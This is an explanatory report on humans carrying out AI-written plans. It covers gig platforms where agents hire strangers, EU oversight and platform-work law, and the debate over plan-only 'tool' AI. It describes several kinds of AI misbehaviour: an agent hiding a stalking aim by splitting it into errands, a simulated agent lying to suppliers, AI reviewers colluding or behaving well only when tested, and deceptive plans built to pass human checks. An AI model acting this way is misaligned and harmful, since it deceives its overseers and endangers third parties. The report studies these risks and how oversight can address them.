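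In YeckehZaare's analysis, tasks that demanded more proof seemed to attract slightly fewer applicants per place, but the link disappeared after adjustment for how long the tasks had been online. Even a clear link would have shown only that workers disliked giving proof. To find out whether workers catch harmful tasks, researchers would need to record who read a task, who declined it and why.

### One aim divided among strangers

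An AI agent can hide the aim of a plan by dividing it into separate tasks. A lawyer who signed up as a worker gives a hypothetical example in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. An agent told to find out a person's daily routine could ask several strangers to make one small observation each. None of them would have to follow or spy on anyone. The harm would come from combining the observations, and only the agent and its owner would see how they fitted together.

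Unlike the workers at Oak Ridge, strangers on a website may never meet. Suppose an agent gives five related errands to people chosen at random. If ten workers are available, there is about a 70% chance that someone gets more than one errand and might notice a connection. With 1,000 workers, the chance falls to about 1%. An agent that wanted to hide its aim could also avoid hiring anyone twice.

Workers who tried to trace a client across several tasks might fail too, because clients can change their displayed names. One account in the February study used three different names. The platform can trace clients more easily because it holds the account records behind the names. But the seven screening rules examined one posting at a time, so they could not have found a harmful combination of ordinary errands. Even a filter that compared every task on RentAHuman would miss errands that an agent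 had posted elsewhere.

One worker's refusal may also offer little protection on an open marketplace, because the client can hire someone else. If 29 people, the median number of applicants in February, considered a harmful task in turn and each independently had a 95% chance of refusing, the client would find someone willing about 77% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁹). A worker could prevent this by reporting the task, but only if someone at the platform reads the report and removes the posting.

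The platform did not seem to check tasks much in its first weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar found that openly fraudulent postings had stayed up and that several problematic postings had a "certified" badge. RentAHuman did automatically restrict some workers. When JURIST's author later registered from Iran, the site said its tasks were not available there.

### The innocent agent

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines how criminal law, mainly in the UK, would treat people whom an AI agent hires to carry out parts of a crime. A worker who unknowingly helps with a crime will often have a good defence, because most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm or knowledge of what one is doing. An innocent agent is someone who is unknowingly used by another person to commit a crime.

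In an old English case, Saunders put poison in an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. His wife had handed over the apple, but she did not know about the poison, so the law treated her much like a tool and held him responsible for setting the events in motion.

The same reasoning can apply when a client uses an AI agent. If someone tells an agent to organise a bank robbery and it hires a stranger to rent a van, the client has a guilty mind and could still be convicted even though the agent did the hiring. The stranger probably has no guilty mind, and to convict them of helping, a court would have to find that they knew the essential facts of the crime.

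Guilt is harder to assign when no person intended the crime. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to make a lot of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register a company and organise meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may not have known about it. An AI agent is not a legal person and, under current law, cannot have a guilty mind, so there may be nobody who is guilty.

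Krook assesses the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker in each of five scenarios. Of these 20 cases, he finds clear liability in one, liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and no liability in nine. Five of those nine are the AI agent, so the count makes the gap in liability look wider than it is. The count also doesn't show how often such crimes would happen. The pyramid scheme is still a convincing example of the gap, because it could end with no one convicted.

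### Choosing not to know

Workers cannot always protect themselves by avoiding questions. Courts can treat a person who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids the facts that would confirm it as if they knew, a principle called wilful blindness. Krook briefly notes that a worker who suspects a crime and takes a "don't ask questions" approach might have the guilty mind the law requires.

The rule on wilful blindness would matter most for tasks that look wrong, such as a request to pass an identity check on a stranger's behalf. A worker who thought this was probably fraud and took the money without asking questions would have a weak claim to innocence. A worker who phoned a library to ask about its opening hours would have had no suspicion to ignore, and carelessness alone does not count as wilful blindness.

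Krook expects that courts may come to require workers to take reasonable care that an AI agent is not giving them unlawful instructions, for example by running checks before they accept a large transfer of money. He also proposes strict liability (liability without proof of a guilty mind) for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. People who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards would face separate offences that require intent.

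The threat of punishment under these rules might lead workers to read tasks more closely and refuse crude abuse like that in the February postings. But it cannot help them catch the harm when a task gives no sign of its aim. For example, a worker hired to make one observation of a person's routine would still not know about the other observations.

Punishing workers for hidden harms could also drive them away from useful tasks. Suppose that one in 1,000 harmless-looking tasks contributes to a crime, and that a worker who does it is fined $10,000. The fines would average $10 a task, and 37.5% of the February postings paid less than that. A worker who refused all such tasks would turn down 999 harmless ones for every harmful one. Krook's limit to commonly known risks would avoid some of this, provided that courts did not treat everything an AI agent requests as a known risk.

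Police and prosecutors might still focus on the workers. A client can use a false identity, while the worker may have supplied a name, a photo and a location as proof of the job. Krook notes that when nobody can identify the client, the worker may be the only person the authorities can find. They would then have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible, even though the worker knew the least about the plan.

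Clients are better placed to prevent harm that comes from the plan as a whole, because they can ask their agents for a list of every task and every person hired. The platform's terms make clients responsible for what their agents do, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde*. That gives clients a reason to read the list, though a busy client may approve it as quickly as developers approve an agent's commands. The terms also require clients to pay the people their agents hire. But payment depends on proof of completion, so a worker who becomes suspicious halfway through an errand may not be paid if they stop. Whether they can safely stop depends partly on platform-work law.

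## European rules on human oversight and workers' rights to stop

Two kinds of European law could help someone who becomes suspicious of an AI system's instructions. One requires organisations to appoint people to oversee certain AI systems. The other gives workers rights against the companies that direct them, including a right to leave dangerous work. Someone who only carries out an AI system's plan can easily be covered by neither.

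### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and safety components of certain regulated products. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it its deployer.

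Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
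- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use an output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The first three abilities help an overseer recognise a problem, and the last two let them stop it. But Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. A company could supply good instructions and a working stop button without finding out whether its overseers catch one harmful output in ten or nine in ten.

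Being aware of automation bias also gives only modest protection. In Skitka's experiment, even the students trained to guard against it followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Article 14 describes the bias as relying too much on a system's output, which fits commission errors better than omission errors. The duty to let overseers watch for faults may partly address omission errors.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who knows the first one's answer may just agree with it. But the rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those settings could lead to someone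 losing their freedom, so the exemption removes the second check where it may be most valuable.

### The worker who carries out the output

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. A person who carries out a system's instructions is therefore not an overseer unless an organisation gives them that role. Employers must also tell workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system at work, but this notice does not give workers the power to override the system.

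Suppose a warehouse uses a high-risk AI system to assign tasks and rate its staff, and appoints a trained shift manager to oversee it. The system sends a worker down an aisle where a stack of pallets is leaning. The worker can see the danger but has no authority over the system, and the manager who could stop it sees only a screen of completed orders. A direct line from the worker to the manager would help, as would a rule letting workers pause their own tasks.

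If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk even when people use it as instructed, Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. That duty belongs to the organisation, so a worker's warning has to reach someone who can act on it. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record rejected outputs, they could provide some of the evidence missing when a nurse or barista quietly declines to do something.

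Many AI systems that write plans may not count as high-risk. Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, hires baristas and sets their shifts, so it is probably close to the employment category. A system that only orders napkins or suggests ways to join pieces of DNA does not obviously belong in any high-risk category. If a system is not high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 do not require anyone to oversee it.

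### Later dates and a weaker training duty

The oversight rules do not apply yet because the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU published in July 2026, postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the rules for systems used in areas such as employment and education will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Delays in writing technical standards and a need for more guidance contributed to the postponement.

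Article 111, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use before these dates from the Act unless their designs change significantly afterwards. A private employer that starts using a recruitment system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to appoint an overseer under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

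The AI Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to AI systems of every risk level. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure that staff who operate or use AI understand it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. This duty might have helped people who follow an AI system's instructions without overseeing it, but it is unclear how many of them count as users.

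### Explanations for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, or Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) explains that the directive bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. Workers can get human review of significant decisions and contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

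All these rights concern decisions about the worker. A courier whose account the app suspends can ask why and have a person review the decision, but the rights don't extend to finding out what is in a parcel or how an errand fits into a client's plan. Human review might still make it safer to refuse a suspicious task, because a courier who lost their account for refusing could explain why to a person.

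The directive may also make refusal less risky for workers by changing who counts as an employee, since employees generally have better protection against arbitrary dismissal. When a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that person is an employee. According to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), the platform then has to prove otherwise, and its use of automated monitoring and decisions can count as evidence of control. Human Rights Watch cites a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify about one in five platform workers as self-employed.

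EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that all but four had missed the deadline. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same reporting. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had put parts of the directive into law, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. As of late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch.

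The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in implementing the platform work directive, though this is slow. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays in introducing the whistle-blower protection directive. New national laws could also make some workers worse off. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the platform work directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protections in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

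### The right to leave dangerous work

A worker's right to stop is much older than AI management. In 1981 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 155, a treaty that protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe puts them in imminent and serious danger. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention 193, gives platform workers a similar right whether or not they are employees. Workers who leave must tell the platform without delay, and the convention protects them from "undue consequences" for leaving.

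Under Convention 193, workers need a reasonable justification for believing they are in danger, but they do not have to be right. Anyone who stops harmful steps will sometimes stop harmless ones too. If workers could be punished for every false alarm, they would have good reason to wait until they were certain, which may be too late.

But the right covers only danger to the worker's own life or health. A similar right would protect a laboratory technician who left because a protocol was about to release a toxic gas. It would not have covered Brooke Levitt, the nurse at UCSF, because the 38½ tablets endangered her patient, not her. The danger also has to be serious and imminent, which excludes most harm that comes from a plan as a whole. For example, someone hired to observe a stranger's routine once is in no danger and has no sign that anyone else is.

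Convention 193 will bind only the countries that ratify it. The ILO adopted it on 12 June 2026, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot apply anywhere before June 2027. Its broad definition of a platform might include RentAHuman. If an automated decision withheld money owed to a worker, the platform would have to review that decision with "appropriate human involvement". This may not help someone who abandons an errand halfway, because the client could argue that no money is owed.

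Some employers in hazardous industries, such as oil drilling and construction, go further and give staff stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that seems unsafe, even if the danger is to someone else. An employer could adapt this for AI-written plans by letting anyone pause a step, on full pay, until someone who knows the whole plan has answered their question. This would make it much easier for workers to act on a suspicion, but it would not reveal a harm they had no reason to suspect.

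### What discourages people from stopping

How often workers use stop-work authority is hard to interpret without knowing how often they should have used it. A company that records three stoppages in a year may have had only three dangerous jobs, or it may have had 300 and workers who were too afraid to stop the rest.

Human Rights Watch interviewed platform workers in the United States and a dozen other countries, and some said that bonuses, ratings and other pressure from the algorithm led them to accept orders for unsafe work. Workers also said they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting without pay. A survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Workers earning so little cannot easily afford to turn down an order. However, these accounts come from a group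 campaigning for stronger protections and do not measure how often workers refused.

A right to leave may also fail to prevent less obvious penalties. For example, a platform might offer a courier fewer orders because stopping had lowered their completion rate. The courier might struggle to prove that this was the reason, and it is unclear whether a lower rating would count as an undue consequence under Convention 193.

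Office workers may follow a bad recommendation even when their jobs are secure. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system's recommendations when its designers had made it fairer, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A rule against punishing people who override a system would help workers who fear punishment, but not those who think the company wants them to accept the system's output.

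People may also fear overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right. A recruiter who follows the system can point to it if the new employee does badly, but one who rejects its suggestion is solely responsible for the mistake if that candidate thrives at a competitor. A manager who wants people to use their judgement therefore has to treat a reasonable override as good work even when it proves unnecessary.

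### Oversight as an excuse to use a flawed system

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm by making flawed government algorithms seem acceptable. Officials may approve an unreliable system they would otherwise have rejected because a person will check its decisions, but that person cannot reliably catch its errors, even when trying hard.

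IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows how human oversight can fail outside government. The EDPS reports that it sometimes gave unsafe or incorrect recommendations, particularly for rare cancers and unusual patients. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. Making the system easier to override would not have made its recommendations good enough to use.

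The AI Act partly answers Green's objection by treating oversight as an addition to other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that, under Article 14, oversight should address risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and risk management. The principle is sensible, but a company under pressure to launch a product may not follow it.

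Publishing evidence about how well oversight works might do more to change that. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who thinks institutions should expect overseers to make mistakes or have bad incentives. Organisations would have to justify using an automated system, rotate its supervisors and share the results of testing them. If a hospital had to disclose that its staff caught only 5% of planted errors, it would have a much harder time presenting them as a safeguard. The proposal would work only if the tests were realistic and someone outside the organisation could check them.

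### Blame for systems that people barely control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator nearest to a failure a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they barely control. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator protects the system and the company that built it.

The EDPS describes a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US investigators found that the distraction impaired the driver's ability to act in time, and that Uber's system had done too little to ensure the driver was supervising it. The driver did something plainly wrong, but a company that pays someone to watch a car that usually drives itself should expect their attention to wander and design for it.

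Elish also argues that people perform badly when they must take over at the last moment in an emergency. People carrying out a plan usually have more time, but they may be easier to blame than a safety driver because they took the harmful action themselves. A gig worker who unknowingly helped with a crime may be the only person the police can find.

Removing all personal responsibility would be a mistake. The pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often, though that feeling may not have been the cause. A fairer rule would match a person's responsibility to what they could see and change. The EDPS recommends that investigators look beyond the person who missed an alert and ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle. They could still find that someone was careless, but the company would also have a reason to fix the alerts.

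### False assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists 12 common assumptions about human oversight that are often wrong. One is that an automated system will hand over control in an unusual situation. The system may not detect the situation as unusual, or may have no way to alert a person. An AI planner with this weakness could issue an ordinary-looking instruction for an unusual case, and nothing would warn the person carrying it out to be more careful.

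Explanations may not always improve oversight. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A simple explanation may make a bad instruction more persuasive without giving the reader any way to test it.

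The EDPS also warns against assuming that the people who review a system have the authority to change it. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised the regulator but could not change how the regulator used the algorithm.

These examples show that each assumption can be wrong, but not how often, because the EDPS selected cases in which oversight had failed. It recommends improving oversight by giving overseers enough time, showing them examples of the system's failures during training, and having two people judge important cases independently. It also recommends that outside auditors examine how much people depend on the system. In Spain, an audit found that police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. The assessments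 may have been good, or officers may have stopped judging for themselves. To tell the difference, auditors would need to know which assessments were wrong.

### What a stop button leaves out

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory published by the research organisation Data & Society, shows how an AI agent can make a mistake that its results do not reveal. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent them all, when it should have calculated averages for each fly and then for the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

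Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand a system, can see what it is doing and can control its behaviour. The developers of the agents they studied put most effort into ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, and less into helping people understand when to use them. Adding a request for approval is easier than writing a clear account of an agent's work.

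A complete record of AI agents' work can still be hard to follow. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and checking every step would have meant reading 7,230 words. Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few details that would reveal an important error, and letting them click on part of a result to see how the agent produced it. They also want employers to decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or tell it to redo the work, and to give those people enough time to do so.

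These proposals are reasonable, but Passi and Singh have not tested whether they help people catch more errors. Their main examples come from a single laboratory. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of developers and the paper on how oversight erodes skills, so the three works are not fully independent evidence.

The laboratory had one simple check of the kind they recommend. Ryo, its lead researcher on the project, plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If they didn't, he knew immediately that something was wrong with the data. But the plot could still look right if the agent matched each label to the wrong video frame, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. To catch that mistake, someone would also have to compare the labels with the original video.

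## The proposal that AI should write plans and people carry them out

Ryo could check the fruit-fly data with a simple plot because he already knew how a fly walks. An AI system much more capable than its users might write plans that depend on facts nobody else knows. Some researchers have proposed making such a system safe by letting it only answer questions and write plans, while people choose a plan and perform every step. People would do the work to keep control, whereas the laboratory workers and baristas carried out AI-written plans mainly because the AI couldn't do the physical work itself.

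### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

The best-known version of this proposal comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought it had neglected the difference between an AI agent and what he called a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the term to a discussion Karnofsky had in July 2011.

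Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces his argument, including his outline of how a tool and an agent would work. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, given the data they have. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results and the alternatives that also score well. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can leave out the instruction to act.

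Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would not be trying to get its suggestion adopted. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect, and a person would decide whether to collect it. He accepted that a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer highest. The driver who followed Waze onto Lake Champlain was using a tool in this sense, and nobody had deceived him. Karnofsky's argument is about deception, which could be more dangerous than unintended error because a deceptive planner can design a plan to pass people's checks.

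### Many AI services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) developed a related idea for AI that outperforms people at almost everything. He argued that such AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translation or engineering design, rather than a single agent with its own goals. Some of these services would develop new ones.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) describes Google Translate and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as separate systems that he saw no reason for anyone to combine. Developers have since built much more general systems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models have designed cloning experiments and managed a café. A company can still give a general model one limited task at a time, but the company then has to enforce the limits itself, because the model can do much more.

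Drexler expected people to keep making the most important decisions. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, which covers an earlier version of his work, explains that strategic decisions have high stakes but are less urgent than many others, so people have time to evaluate options an AI system suggests. He accepted that speed and quality would favour AI control of many other decisions.

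Drexler also distinguished between two ways of selecting advice. Suppose plan A would save a company £10 million and plan B would save £7 million, but managers would accept A 50% of the time and B 90%. If an AI system scores each plan by the savings it expects after showing the plan to the managers, A scores 5 and B scores 6.3, so the system picks B. It can also raise either score by making the plan sound better than it is. If it instead assumes that the managers will carry out whichever plan it shows them, A scores 10 and B scores 7, so it picks A, and persuading the managers would not raise either score.

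A system that selected plans on the assumption that people would carry them out would fit Karnofsky's description of a tool. But developers would have to make sure that it worked this way, and a commenter pointed out that Karnofsky's outline leaves open whether it would. Drexler himself warned that competition might favour AI systems with misleadingly attractive messages.

Karnofsky's and Drexler's ideas together give a demanding version of the proposal. The AI system has no email account, money or tools, and works from a fixed set of data. It offers several plans with their costs and risks, and scores each as if people had already agreed to it. Other AI systems criticise the plans. People who know the aim then choose a plan and carry it out.

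Having people carry out the AI's plans would have prevented some of the errors in the earlier cases, such as Mona's order for 6,000 napkins, because a barista would have had to place the order.

### The objection that danger lies in the plan

In a 2008 essay, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI system might use a laboratory worker who did not know what they were helping to make. He returned to the scenario in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. In the 2022 version, the AI system pays or persuades the worker, who does not know that the client is an AI.

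The laboratory worker only implements the plan, because nothing they see reveals the harm. But the scenario is a weak objection to the demanding version of the proposal, in which the AI could not contact strangers, and the people following its plan would know that an AI wrote it and could read all of it.

Yudkowsky addressed plan-only AI more directly in September 2021, in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They discussed a system that writes plans for people to look at and never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked why it would matter that the plan passed through people before affecting the world. He argued that a dangerous design produced by an AI system would be no safer if a person copied it into an email than if the system sent it.

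Several writers have added to the argument. Yudkowsky asked readers of the 2021 conversation not to call any one of his replies his main point, so the following list is a reconstruction and not a summary of his view:

1. People want very capable AI for goals that they cannot work out how to reach themselves.
2. To find a plan that reaches such a goal, an AI system has to search through many possible courses of action and select one by its predicted results.
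3. Most plans that would reach a very hard goal are dangerous, because gaining resources and removing obstacles help with almost any goal.
4. People cannot foresee all the important effects of a plan that they could not have invented.
5. A plan's effects depend on its steps much more than on who performs them.

If all five are true, people who faithfully carry out such a plan will probably cause serious harm without meaning to. Taking away the AI's ability to act would not help much, because the search has already produced a dangerous plan.

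### How hard the goal has to be

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post based on a conversation with the AI researcher John Wentworth, applies the argument to a plan for curing cancer. Ngo replied that if the argument worked for every goal, a program that finds a way to win at chess would be dangerous, but chess programs have beaten grandmasters without harming anyone. He asked what made curing cancer or founding a billion-dollar company different.

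Other commenters answered that chess is cut off from the rest of the world. Programmers can describe every legal move and what counts as winning, so the program searches only through those moves and not through plans such as drugging its opponent. To found a company, a system must understand people, money and competitors. Ngo accepted this but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than with tasks half or ten times as hard. One commenter acknowledged that nobody knows where the threshold is.

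Ngo also guessed that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. But a computer can check a formal proof, and nobody has to act on a proof to find out whether it is right. Yudkowsky had also treated mathematics as unusually safe in the 2021 conversation. An AI system that safely proved hard theorems would therefore do little to settle their disagreement about plans for the physical world.

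Yudkowsky concentrates on very hard goals because he thinks safe but weak AI would not stop someone else from building a dangerous system. In the list published by MIRI, he compares weak AI to a sponge, which is safe but does not prevent a disaster. He thinks people would need to use AI for a task large enough to stop those other groups. Ngo suggested less extreme possibilities, such as monitoring AI projects so closely that the United States and China could trust each other enough to work together.

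The objection therefore concerns the most ambitious use of plan-only AI. A café that wants a weekly order, or a travel company that wants an itinerary for Japan, does not need a plan that no person could have invented. For tasks like these, evidence from people who have followed AI-written plans is a better guide than an argument about much more powerful systems.

### Whether most successful plans would be dangerous

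Rob Bensinger of MIRI defends the claim about dangerous plans with a thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines taking every plan that anyone could write down for building a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain, discarding those that would fail, and picking one of the rest at random. He thinks carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody designed it to.

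Bensinger thinks only a tiny minority of the plans that would succeed at a very hard task are safe. He argues that such a plan usually has to produce a great deal of knowledge and technology, which could also do harm. It is more likely to succeed if it secures extra resources, including many that people need, and removes people who might interfere. Plans that people write seldom go this far because their authors share human values and limits.

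Real AI systems do not pick plans at random, however, because they learn from what people have written and developers train them to give answers that people approve of. If someone asks a language model how to get more customers into a café, it is much more likely to suggest a loyalty card than closing every other café in the city.

Bensinger replies that a system can learn to imitate people without becoming like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud. He expects the difference to matter once a system can do things people cannot. Evidence from current systems cannot settle this, but there is already some evidence that AI plans can include harmful means. In Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, an agent pursuing profit lied to suppliers and promised refunds it never paid. This is much less harmful than killing everyone, but the agent also had a much easier goal.

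How often a planner produces safe plans affects how much a human check is worth. Suppose a reviewer approves 99% of safe plans and only 1% of harmful ones, much better than most people did in the earlier studies. The table shows what would happen with three hypothetical planners.

| Safe plans, as a share of all the planner's plans | Harmful plans, as a share of those approved |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% |
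| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The same reviewer is an excellent safeguard with the best planner, but with the worst planner, almost every plan the reviewer approves is harmful. Two people can therefore agree about how good reviewers are and still disagree completely about how well human review works, if one pictures a planner that is usually sensible and the other pictures something close to Bensinger's random sample.

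A commenter on the cancer discussion argued that the rarity of good plans need not be a problem, because anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can use those judgements to train a system to find the good ones. Another commenter objected that judging a difficult plan might take ten hours. If only one plan in ten billion were good, reading plans until one turned up would take about 11 million years.

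The first commenter replied that people could start with bad plans instead of waiting for a perfect one. They could say which of two bad plans was closer to a good one, and a system could learn from many such comparisons. Researchers have used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. It is a good answer to the worry about reading time, but it depends on people choosing the better plan. If they consistently prefer plans whose worst effects are hidden, the system will learn to write more plans like that.

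### Checking a plan and inventing one

The claim that people cannot check what they could not invent is probably the most disputed part of the argument. In the list published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that no output powerful enough to prevent disaster is also simple enough for people to check. Such a plan would rely on things the AI system had discovered and its readers did not know. If people could predict all the plan's effects, he says, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

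Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every area of research and development. An engineer who could not have designed a better battery can still measure how long it lasts. In mathematics, a computer may take only a few hours to check a proof that took a century to find.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. A person from the thirteenth century could read a correct design and still not understand why cold air would come out, because the machine depends on physics that nobody knew then. But they could build it, feel the cold air and confirm that the machine did what its inventor had promised.

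People can feel whether an air conditioner cools the air, but they would have much more trouble confirming that it does nothing else. Some refrigerants damage the ozone layer, and nobody could learn this by standing in front of the machine. People need to know whether an AI-written plan has harmful side effects as well as whether it achieves its aim, and Christiano's point is strongest when they are checking only the aim.

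Trying a plan on a small scale can reveal some side effects. Scientists ran GPT-5's cloning protocols in a harmless system, so a bad protocol wasted little more than their time. This approach works badly when harm appears only at full scale, takes years to emerge or cannot be undone. It also fails if a deceptive planner writes a plan that works well in trials.

Christiano is more hopeful, partly because AI systems could help people check plans. According to the forum discussion, he thinks people could use AI to extend their own thinking without relying on a dangerous search for plans. A possible counterargument in the post is that a system that helps people think about anything important may already have to search for useful plans, which would bring back the original problem.

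Several AI systems could also check one another. Yudkowsky warns that very capable systems might cooperate against people, for example by agreeing to approve each other's designs in return for a share of the gains. Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile and that people can readily prevent it. People could partly test for collusion by planting known errors in a plan and seeing whether the AI reviewer reports them. However, a system that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests.

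People may not check plans as well as they could. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most participants who could not edit the flawed currency plan trusted it, although it had only two main steps. Specialists with a month to study an important plan would surely do better, but that plan might be much harder to check.

### Plans that nobody can write in advance

Google Maps, Karnofsky's example, can show a whole route before the driver leaves. Nate Soares, who also worked at MIRI, points out in a comment on the cancer post that many hard tasks can't be fully planned in advance like this. A scientist chooses the next experiment after seeing the result of the last one. If each experiment has three possible results, a plan for ten rounds has to cover 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of results. Some results may also force the scientist to rethink the whole problem.

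Soares concludes that a planner faced with such a task can do only a few things. It can fail to find a plan, write one that tells people to run another AI system, which they then have to make safe too, or ask for each new result and reply with the next step. He accepts that some important tasks, perhaps including finding a cure for cancer, might not need plans of this kind.

OpenAI's cloning experiment with GPT-5 already worked partly in this last way. In a more dangerous project run this way, there would be no complete plan for the people doing the work to see. They would have that day's instructions and a general idea of the aim, much like the baristas who worked for Mona.

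People carry out a plan slowly, one step at a time, which also gives them time to notice that something has gone wrong. An AI system that acted directly might finish the whole project before anyone had read the first result. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky accepted that a planner that solves only imagined problems might be noticeably less dangerous than an agent. He still thought it would be dangerous, because someone could turn it into an agent with very little extra code.

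### Refusing plans that nobody understands

People could refuse any plan they do not understand. A company might require staff to explain in their own words what each step does, why the plan needs it and what would happen if it went wrong. This rule could stop harmful plans that reviewers would otherwise let through, because staff could reject a plan without finding a specific error in it.

Strict review would also stop useful plans. A strict reviewer might have rejected GPT-5's best cloning protocol, for example, because it broke with normal practice. Ngo suggested limiting a planner to short, general descriptions, which would leave less room for hidden harm. Yudkowsky joked that he could easily write a safe program that printed an instruction for Ngo to save the world. The program would be safe because it left all the difficult thinking to Ngo.

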